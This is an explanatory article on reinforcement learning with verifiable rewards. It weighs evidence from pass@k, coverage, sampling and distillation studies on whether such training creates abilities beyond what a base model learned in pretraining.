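# Can reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards take language models beyond their pretraining?

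## How the training works and what the question asks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on their own attempts at problems whose answers a computer program can check. The model writes many solutions to a problem, such as one from a mathematics competition. The program compares each final answer with the known one, and the training makes solutions that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. Developers used RLVR to train the "reasoning models" that appeared from late 2024 onwards, and it made them much better at mathematics and programming. Some researchers think RLVR gives a model abilities it did not have, so that it could keep improving from its own experience as long as it had enough problems and computing power. Others think RLVR makes the model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, and that earlier training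 on text sets the limit of its abilities.

### From pretraining to a reward

That earlier training on text is called pretraining. An optimiser adjusts the model's weights over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text well but answers questions unreliably. All later training is called post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into supervised fine-tuning (in which the model learns to imitate example responses), training on human preferences, and RLVR. RLVR researchers use "base model" slightly more loosely, to mean the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. This is usually the pretrained model itself, but in programming experiments it is often a model that has already had some fine-tuning.

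Lambert reproduces estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computing. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%. If reinforcement learning can only bring out what pretraining put in, these companies have moved most of their computing to a stage that can improve models only up to a limit.

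Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, randomly samples one token according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. It repeats this until the response ends. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over possible responses. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy, and they call a complete response sampled during training a rollout.

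The verifier is the program that checks the outcome. For a mathematics problem, it extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one; for a programming task, it runs the code against a set of unit tests; and for a formal proof, it is a proof checker. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the verifier as a function that takes the prompt and the response and returns 1 or 0. The aim of the training is to raise the average of that number over the training problems. Because the number depends only on the outcome, a rollout that reaches the right answer by a bad argument gets 1, and a careful derivation with a slip in the last line gets 0.

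### One training step

The most common algorithm for updating the weights from these 0-or-1 rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, usually needs a second network, about as large as the model, to predict the reward the model will get. GRPO doesn't use that network and instead compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of the other rollouts for the same prompt.

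A step begins when the current model produces a group of rollouts for one problem. The verifier scores each of them, and each rollout receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The optimiser then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage because the verifier doesn't identify which tokens mattered. Clipping helps keep the change small by removing the incentive to push a token's probability further once the ratio of its new to its old value has left a narrow band around 1. Many recipes also subtract a penalty, the KL divergence, that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model. Some omit this penalty to let the policy move further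 from that model.

In a group of eight rollouts of which two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one an advantage of about −0.58. Training reinforces rare successes more strongly than common ones. A correct rollout has an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only correct one of the eight, but only +0.38 if seven are correct. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt than older methods, because it measures a response only against the others in its group.

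If none of the eight rollouts is correct, every reward is 0, so the mean and every numerator are 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). All eight advantages are then exactly zero, and the model learns nothing about the problem despite the computation used. A KL penalty can still shift the weights, and a bonus for correct layout can still give rollouts different rewards, but neither teaches the model any mathematics. A group in which all eight are correct is just as uninformative, because its advantages are also zero.

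To work around this, the recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops every group whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 responses to each candidate problem before training and kept only problems with 1 to 15 correct responses. The smaller models solved none of their graph puzzles, a type of task rare in pretraining text, in 16 tries, so the researchers had to switch to models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to get any training signal.

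The dispute over RLVR comes from this mechanism. If a single rollout succeeds with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. For G = 16, that is about 15% when p is 1%, and about 0.16% when p is one in ten thousand. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used 32 problems per step, 16 rollouts per problem and 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. But it went through its problem set only 1.6 times, so each problem came up once or twice. The model would almost certainly have earned no reward on a problem it solved once in ten thousand attempts. Its success rate on such a problem could improve only indirectly, through training on easier problems, which changes the weights used for all problems. Much of the evidence in the debate concerns how far this indirect effect goes.

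### Counting what a model can solve

An ordinary benchmark score gives the chance that a single response is right. To find out whether a model can solve a problem at all, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The measure comes from work on program synthesis. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test OpenAI's Codex on 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

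Drawing exactly k samples per problem and looking for a success gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues therefore draw a larger number n of samples (200 in their case), count the number c that pass, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer, so the formula gives the chance that a random set of k contains at least one. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate c/n and compute 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, but on average this comes out too low. With ten samples, one of them correct, and k = 5, the formula gives 0.5, since the lone success falls into half of all sets of five. The shortcut gives 0.41.

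If the true success rate p of a single sample is known, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This grows with k faster than one might expect. The rates of 17% and 0.5% in the table below come from two of Chen and colleagues' example problems.

| Success rate of one sample | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% |
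| 0.5% | 8% | 72% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% | 10% |

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (k = 256). If training raises its success rate on that problem to 60%, the single-sample score rises sixtyfold, which looks like a new ability, but pass@256 only rises from 92% to nearly 100%. Both figures are correct, and much of the literature is about which one matters.

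The set of problems that a model solves within a given number of samples is its coverage, or reasoning boundary. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that coverage keeps growing with the number of samples over four orders of magnitude, so the boundary is less sharp than the word suggests. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, one model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The extra successes are usable there because tests can identify the repairs that work. Without such a check, pass@k measures what the model could achieve if, as Chen and colleagues put it, an oracle selected the best of the k samples.

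### Where the question came from

*DeepSeekMath* raised this doubt in February 2024, before the term RLVR existed. It compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on two mathematics benchmarks, using pass@k and Maj@k, the accuracy of the most common answer among k samples. Training raised Maj@k but left pass@k unchanged. The paper concluded that training seemed to raise the probability of correct responses that were already among the model's likely ones, and that it had not improved "fundamental capabilities". It said its set-up might be responsible, since training used only questions from the earlier fine-tuning stage and a simple sampling method. The evidence was also limited, because the paper tested one fine-tuned model and used a learned reward model instead of a strict verifier.

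The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" came in November 2024 with Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models on which Lambert worked. Tülu 3 added a stage of training against automatic checks to the usual post-training recipe. Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described R1-Zero, a model trained by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained base model, without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. Fixed rules determined the reward by checking the answer and the layout. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the average single-sample score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. Responses grew longer during training, and the model increasingly rechecked its steps and tried alternatives, although nobody had shown it examples of doing so.

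DeepSeek's researchers argued that training on human-written solutions caps a model at the level of its examples and keeps it from finding "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". In their view, a model that learns only from whether its results are correct has no such cap, and they described R1-Zero's training as "self-evolution". The AIME scores are not enough to show whether they were right, because a base model could average 15.6% on single samples either with a small chance of solving nearly every problem or with no chance on most of them.

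Reinforcement learning had produced new strategies in games, most famously in AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Yue and colleagues tested whether RLVR did the same for language models or made use of reasoning that the base model already had. They measured pass@k and found that base models overtake their trained versions at large k, which set off most of the later debate.

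### Three meanings of "beyond pretraining"

People who disagree about whether RLVR goes beyond pretraining often have different boundaries in mind.

The strictest boundary is the base model's support, the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary some positive probability, so its support includes every possible text up to its length limit, even proofs of unproved theorems. By this definition, RLVR stays within the base model's support, but so would any other training. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts (k), even drawing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each random attempt has a one in 10 to the power of 1,000 chance of producing a particular 200-token solution. However, many experiments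 use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, so some responses do have a probability of exactly zero.

A more useful definition places a problem beyond the base model if the model does not solve it within any practical number of samples. Yue and colleagues drew up to 1,024 samples per problem on their hardest benchmarks. This definition can be tested, but where the boundary falls depends on k, the number of samples. A problem with a success rate of one in ten thousand per sample will very probably look unsolvable at k = 256, but at k = 30,000 the model has a 95% chance of solving it at least once. A finding that RLVR did or did not expand what a model can solve therefore holds only for a particular k, and opposite findings at different k can both be right.

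Another question is whether the training data contained a skill at all, which is separate from whether the model shows that skill within a given number of samples. A technique may appear thousands of times in the pretraining text and yet turn up so rarely in the model's output that no practical number of samples would show it. A base model may also solve, on its first try, a kind of puzzle that nobody ever wrote down. The origin of a skill is very hard to establish for large models. The Qwen2.5 models, which much RLVR research relies on, were trained on 18 trillion tokens, and searching that much text for a skill is harder than searching it for a sentence. Rahman and colleagues roughly rank subjects by exposure, with mathematics high, science moderate and graph puzzles low. For firmer answers, experimenters need models whose entire training data they control.

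Familiar steps can also combine into something new, which complicates all three readings. Suppose a solution has 40 steps, and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The whole solution then succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts. If training raises each step to 98%, the whole succeeds 45% of the time. At the level of single steps this is sharpening, meaning that probability has moved towards responses the model already favoured. For the whole problem it is expansion by the standard of most sampling budgets, because a few hundred samples from the base model would almost never have contained the solution. If nobody had combined those 40 steps before, the result is also new to the world, even though each step was already known. Mathematicians mostly work with known techniques too, so a definition of novelty that excludes recombination would exclude much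 of what people count as discovery.

### Where the reward comes from

Whether a model could keep improving without limit also depends on who supplies the answers. In standard RLVR, every training problem comes with a known answer or a set of tests. The checking is automatic, but every new problem still needs a new answer from somewhere. For this reason, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) places this arrangement on the lowest rung of a five-rung ladder, together with case-by-case human judgment. As problems approach the limits of human expertise, such answers become expensive and eventually impossible to get.

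Weak supervision means training with few answers or unreliable ones. Rahman and colleagues trained models on as few as 8 problems and, in other runs, corrupted the stored answers for up to 90% of the training problems. With 8 problems, a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics gained about 30 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard benchmark, by the time its training reward levelled off. A Llama model trained in the same way gained about 11 points. Eight problems cannot contain much mathematics, so most of the 30-point gain must draw on abilities the model already had. The gap between the two models supports this conclusion.

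Unsupervised training uses no outside answers, so the reward comes from the model's own outputs. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call such rewards intrinsic and distinguish two types. One rewards the model for confidence, such as giving high probability to the tokens it produces. The other rewards agreement among rollouts. If five of eight rollouts answer 12 and three answer 15, each rollout that answered 12 gets a reward of 1 and each that answered 15 gets 0. GRPO then proceeds as usual, with advantages of +0.77 and −1.29. If the true answer is 15, this step trains the model towards the wrong answer.

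Self-supervised training takes its answers from ordinary unlabelled text, which is abundant and not written by the model. The model reasons about how a passage will continue, and the reward depends on whether it then correctly predicts the next token or the next stretch of text. In another version, the reward depends on how much the reasoning improved the prediction. Terminology varies. Rahman and colleagues use "self-supervised" for rewards based on the model's own majority vote, while He and colleagues place rewards from unlabelled text in a branch of unsupervised RLVR that they call external.

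A reward can also come from the rules of an environment. A proof checker can accept or reject a proof of a statement that nobody has proved before, and the rules of a game determine who has won. Once people have written the checker or the rules, these can be used to judge any number of new attempts without a stored answer for each. Yang and colleagues put these rewards on the middle rung of their ladder, alongside confidence and majority votes, because no person judges the individual attempt in either case. Unlike confidence and majority votes, however, a proof checker's verdict does not depend on which answers the model is likely to give. The two highest rungs concern the supply of problems. On the fourth, tasks and environments arise during the training itself. On the fifth, which Yang and colleagues describe as an idealised loop, tasks, rewards and model all develop together, and people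 set only the goals and the safety limits.

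## The view that training concentrates what the base model already knows

On this view, RLVR adds no solutions beyond those the base model can already reach, and it may lose some of the rarest. Yue and colleagues, who make the fullest case for this view, write that the reasoning abilities of trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". They limit the claim to current methods and leave open whether much longer training could do more.

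### Pass@k before and after training

Most of the models they compared came from other groups. For mathematics they took Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, along with the counterparts that the SimpleRLZoo project had trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. They added Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models with strong AIME scores. The tests were six mathematics benchmarks, from the school-level GSM8K to AIME 2024, plus three programming benchmarks and two of mathematics with diagrams. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6. (At a temperature of 1, sampling follows the model's probabilities exactly; lower values favour the likeliest tokens.)

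With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained model solves more problems than the base model in every domain. The base model improves faster as k increases, catches up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts, and ends up solving more. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative science questions, the 32B base model solves about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO score nearly 30 points higher than their base models at k = 1, but the base models overtake them as k increases.

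A model can reach a correct number by luck, and more attempts give it more chances. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to questions that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Luck evidently plays some part, but about the same part for both models. It can hardly explain the programming results, where a solution has to pass every unit test and the curves cross all the same. (Whether success in hundreds of attempts is a good measure of ability is a separate dispute.)

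Newer models show a similar pattern. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and drew 512 samples per problem from the base and trained models on 120 AIME problems. The trained model led by 8 to 10 points at up to 64 attempts per problem, but at 256 attempts it solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model solved 61.6%. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, repeated the comparison with Qwen3-14B on 30 problems. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points, while the number of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 20 to 19. A difference of one problem could easily be due to chance, and Verma calls the result decisive only for that set-up. Verma cancelled a planned longer run because of this result, so the experiment does not test claims that prolonged training behaves differently.

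### Coverage over the course of a run

To see when coverage changes, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 held-out problems from the same collection and on a separate benchmark, MATH500 (also written MATH-500). Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@256, as percentages.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, training problems | Omni-MATH, test problems | MATH500 |
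|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

On the test problems, single-attempt accuracy nearly triples while coverage falls by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. By step 150, the model has made most of its accuracy gain and lost less than a point of coverage. On MATH500, its coverage at that step is slightly above the base model's. Most of the coverage loss comes in the next 300 steps, which add only 3.2 points of accuracy on the test problems.

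Some of the lost coverage could come from repeating a small training set rather than from RLVR itself. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through the 2,000 problems almost 29 times. Accuracy on the training problems rises by another 16 points after step 150, which suggests that by then the model was largely fitting those particular problems. The run was also short, at about 460,000 rollouts, less than a tenth of what R1-Zero used. When the researchers raised the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k at large k improved a little but stayed below the base model's. They could run this version for only 220 steps.

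In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the loss. Because groups of attempts that are all wrong contribute nothing to GRPO updates, problems the model already solves fairly often determine how the weights change. An update that favours the usual approach can make the unusual approach that a hard problem needs even less likely. They sorted the 500 MATH500 questions by how many of 256 attempts a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got right. Of the 78 questions with 65 to 128 successes, 83% moved into the top group (129 or more) after training. Of the 18 questions with one to four successes, 11 stayed in that range and three dropped to zero.

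Kim and colleagues conclude that training sacrifices the hardest problems, but those three questions are weak evidence for it. A question with one success in 256 attempts has a 37% chance of having none in another 256 attempts by the unchanged model. If the 18 questions were spread evenly over one to four successes, two or three of them would be expected to drop to zero by chance alone. The data do show that the hardest questions gained very little, since total coverage was 97.2% before training and 97.0% after.

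Trained models also give less varied responses, but this accounts for only part of their loss at large k. Yue and colleagues tested whether more randomness would recover the rare solutions. They raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy, a measure of how evenly probability spreads over the possible next tokens, matched the base model's. On the AMC23 competition problems, this took a temperature of 0.9. The trained model then did slightly better at large k but remained below the base model.

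*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) argues that the way GRPO learns reduces the variety of a model's solutions more than learning to answer correctly does by itself. It compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Both methods started from the same 3-billion-parameter model and were compared at about the same single-attempt accuracy. On a measure of how many distinct solutions the model still finds, GRPO scored 0.268 late in training. Fine-tuning scored 0.471 with one solution per problem and up to 0.766 with several.

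### Which problems, and which solutions

Pass@k can stay level even if a model gains some problems and loses others, so Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a range of about fifty LiveCodeBench programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. Both models solved 19 of these, the starting model alone solved four, and the trained model alone solved one, which may be a real gain or luck in sampling.

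Two models can solve the same problem in different ways. To compare the solutions, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | prompt and earlier tokens))

Here T is the length of the text in tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. They took 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained model for each of two AIME problems, and calculated the base model's perplexity on all of them. The perplexities of the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, which means that the base model gave their tokens relatively high probability.

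Results on two problems are weak evidence for a general claim about reasoning. Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide the few tokens that a solution depends on. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on five choices, each of which the base model would make 1% of the time. Those choices make the solution ten billion times less likely than if the base model were certain of them, but they raise its perplexity by only about 2%.

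The changes RLVR makes do seem to be this sparse. Zhang and colleagues let the base model write each response but replaced its token with the trained model's first choice wherever the two models' first choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This raised the base model's accuracy on AIME from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone raised it to 13.2%. Similarly, Verma found that in Qwen3-14B, the 5% of tokens the base model was least certain about accounted for half of the total change in log-probability.

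This supports the sharpening view in that the base model can write 96% of a better solution itself, and a single opening word gives a third of the improvement. But the other 4% matters too. When Zhang and colleagues kept the "Alright" opening but used the base model's first choice at those positions, accuracy reached only 14.7%. The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone and 61.6% for the base model, though the mixture's lead over the base model was not statistically significant. The trained model had evidently learned choices that were useful on more problems than it could solve by itself. Zhang and colleagues do not take this as proof that any of the solutions were beyond the base model.

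### How much of the base model's reach RLVR uses

If the base model sets the limit, the remaining distance to it can be measured by the sampling efficiency gap, which Yue and colleagues define as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. A gap of zero would mean that the trained model solves as many problems in one attempt as the base model solves in 256. They compared six algorithms on the Omni-MATH problems: PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO. In their tabulated test scores, the gap ranged from 41 points (RLOO) to 45 points (ReMax). DAPO reached the highest accuracy on the training problems, but it needed three to six times as many samples per batch.

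The differences between algorithms are small compared with the gap they all leave between first-attempt accuracy and the share of problems the base model solves within 256 attempts. A developer who fully accepted the sharpening view would still have good reason to invest in RLVR, because solving all of those problems on the first attempt would raise accuracy from 10% to 69%. However, the size of the gap depends on the choice of 256 as the limit, and it counts lucky guesses as part of what the model can do.

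### Similar gains without training

If RLVR only redistributes probability, a better way of sampling from the base model should produce the same improvement. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They raised the base model's probability for each whole response to a power α, using α = 4, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. The resulting distribution, which they called the power distribution, makes likely responses more likely and unlikely ones less likely.

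Lowering the temperature differs from sharpening whole responses because it sharpens one token at a time, without regard to what follows. Suppose a model can write only three responses, *ab* with probability 40%, and *ba* and *bb* with 30% each. The first token is then *b* 60% of the time. Sharpening token by token with α = 4 strengthens that preference and reduces the probability of *ab* to about 16%. Sharpening whole responses with the same α raises it to 61%, because *ab* is the most likely complete response. In mathematics, token-by-token sharpening can likewise favor a first step with many mediocre continuations over one that leads to a single good solution.

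Calculating the power distribution directly would require summing over every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then rewrites everything after a randomly chosen position in the text so far. The algorithm keeps either the old version or the new one, favouring the one with the higher probability under the base model. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block. The method uses no reference answers, verifier or training, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

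On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone therefore accounts for two thirds of GRPO's apparent gain. Power sampling also kept the base model's coverage at large k, while GRPO's coverage levelled off. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling beat models that GRPO had trained only on mathematics. Its largest lead there, 73.2% against 13.4% for Phi-3.5-mini, reflects the training run more than the sampler, because GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3%.

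The result is weaker on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues ran power sampling on three base models and compared it with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, so the comparison excludes the gain from lowering the temperature. Power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the RLVR gain on MATH500. On AIME it gave no consistent gain and never did meaningfully better than always choosing the most likely token. The sampler may have failed on AIME, since the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. The experiments show that a large part of the improvement on easier problems requires no change to the weights, but they leave open whether sharper sampling could in principle match RLVR on harder ones.

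### Traces of pretraining in the trained model

Unlike the experiments above, *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) could check the base models' pretraining data, because the researchers pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open data. The data included mathematical text and three sets of worked problems, each with a recognisable format: TinyGSM's solutions are short programs, OpenMathInstruct1's are code in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2's are ordinary prose. The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K questions with reinforcement learning and tracked which format the models used.

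Almost every run converged on a single format, usually within the first pass through the questions, and accuracy rose most during that convergence. One small model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the more accurate TinyGSM style, and ended up using TinyGSM almost exclusively. Some runs converged on a less accurate format. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model settled on that style instead and its accuracy fell. With all three datasets in the mixture, the 1-billion-parameter model moved to prose, although prose had been its rarest format and TinyGSM its most accurate. In one small model that the researchers followed closely, pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training.

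So the habits that RLVR amplifies can come directly from identifiable pretraining data. Some findings in *Echo Chamber*, though, concern ability as well as the choice of format. Training on GSM8K's school problems raised one model's score on the harder MATH-500 from 33.4% to 43.6%, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign of better general skill. That model had seen problems similar to those in MATH during pretraining, so the gain may still draw on what it learned then. On AIME, pass@64 improved even though pass@1 hardly moved, the reverse of the usual pattern.

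Zhao and colleagues also found that a stronger KL penalty preserved some variety in format and kept pass@64 stable, with little loss of accuracy. Yue and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to their run left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. The two groups used different models and penalty strengths, and it remains unclear whether staying close to the base model protects coverage.

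Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied 13 public checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, saved between steps 200 and 2,600 of its RLVR stage. They planted arithmetic mistakes in correct GSM8K solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and recorded the model's internal activations as it processed the text. They then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to detect the mistakes from those activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, with no trend. Another probe, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer token but close to chance at the intermediate reasoning steps.

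Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changes how the model delivers an answer but not how it represents mistakes internally. The evidence fits that conclusion but is narrow. Accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain, and the series starts 200 steps into training, so it would miss any earlier change. Coverage did not shrink, as pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or three more of the 128 sampled problems. They present the study as a result for one model and one task.

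### The contrast with distillation

Yue and colleagues compared RLVR with distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written solutions, to check whether a small model could learn to solve new problems by another method. If it could not, its failure to do so under RLVR would mean little. They used DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k is well above the base model's at every k measured, whereas the base model overtakes the RLVR-trained version as k increases. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation introduces reasoning patterns that the base model lacked.

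Kim and colleagues later narrowed this conclusion by testing whether the benefit of distillation came from the teacher's way of reasoning or from its knowledge. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions by QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, but only for problems that the small model already solved at least once in 256 attempts. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but with many attempts per problem the base model solved more than the fine-tuned one, just as with RLVR. By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size solved 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512.

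They inferred from this that distillation widens coverage only when it brings new knowledge. However, DeepSeek's student was also trained on far more data, some 800,000 solutions compared with at most about 30,000 for theirs. The conference version, *RLVR vs. Distillation*, reduces the claim about new knowledge to a conjecture and firmly concludes only that distillation does not always widen coverage.

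Another experiment by Kim and colleagues fits the sharpening view less well. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct solutions raised its test accuracy by only 0.8 points, to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it on the RLVR-trained model's solutions raised it to 74.2%, level with the trained model itself. They conclude that RLVR produced good responses that had been absent from the base model's output. But the trained model may instead have been repeating the best of the base model's solutions far more consistently. Because the base model's correct solutions also included clumsy and lucky ones, the trained model's solutions would then be better training data even if none were new.

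In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher scores every token, so the student learns from its own attempts, as in RLVR. The results also look similar. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports on three small Qwen3 models trained with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. After training, their single-attempt accuracy never exceeded their original coverage, the share of problems they could solve at least once in 32 or 48 attempts. Coverage itself barely grew in most cases. The clearest exception was the 4-billion-parameter student on AIME 2026, whose coverage rose from 40% to 70%.

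The range of training problems matters too. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), students trained only on GSM8K could fall below their base model on other benchmarks, even with a stronger teacher. Adding 10% of broader data lifted an 8-billion-parameter student above its base model on all five benchmarks. A narrow range of training problems may also partly explain RLVR's narrow effect in small experiments.

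In the comparison with distillation, the students' pass@k curves also do not show whether the teacher's advantage came from its pretraining, as the sharpening view implies, or from its own reinforcement learning. Either could explain it, because the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had a far larger base model than its students and had also been through large-scale reinforcement learning.

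## The view that training can create abilities the base model lacks

Researchers who hold this view agree that RLVR often only sharpens the base model's existing abilities. They think this happens when the base model can already solve the training problems within a modest number of attempts, because making those solutions reliable earns all the available reward. To show that RLVR can do more, they try to train models to solve problems that the base model fails no matter how many attempts it gets.

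### A longer run on more kinds of problem

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and had trained on too narrow a range of problems. In *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning), they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps, compared with 450 in the run where Yue and colleagues saw coverage fall. The 136,000 training problems covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following precise instructions. The starting model was one of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, which had already learned from R1's written solutions.

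Long runs tend to stall because the model settles too early on a few kinds of response. ProRL used a KL penalty to slow this down. In the version of GRPO that Yang and colleagues describe, the penalty on each token depends on r, the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy:

penalty = r − ln r − 1

If the two models give a token the same probability, r is 1 and the penalty is zero. If training has raised a token's probability from 5% to 50%, r is 0.1 and the penalty is about 1.4, which the algorithm multiplies by a small coefficient. Over a long run, such penalties grow until they cancel the reward for improving further. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the policy, and restarted the optimiser's internal state. Each reset brings r back to 1 for every token, so the penalty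 limits how fast the model changes without keeping it close to the model it started from.

Training raised first-attempt accuracy by about 15 percentage points on mathematics and about 55 on logic puzzles. On some puzzle tasks, the starting model never produced a correct answer in any of the samples Liu and colleagues drew, while the trained model succeeded every time. The trained model also solved problems from boxnet, a planning task that was not in its training set and that the starting model could not do.

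On several mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 rose but coverage, measured by pass@128, stayed level or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model already had a high pass@128 on most of these benchmarks. Coverage grew most where the starting model was weakest, which would explain why experiments on familiar mathematics reach the opposite conclusion from experiments on unusual puzzles.

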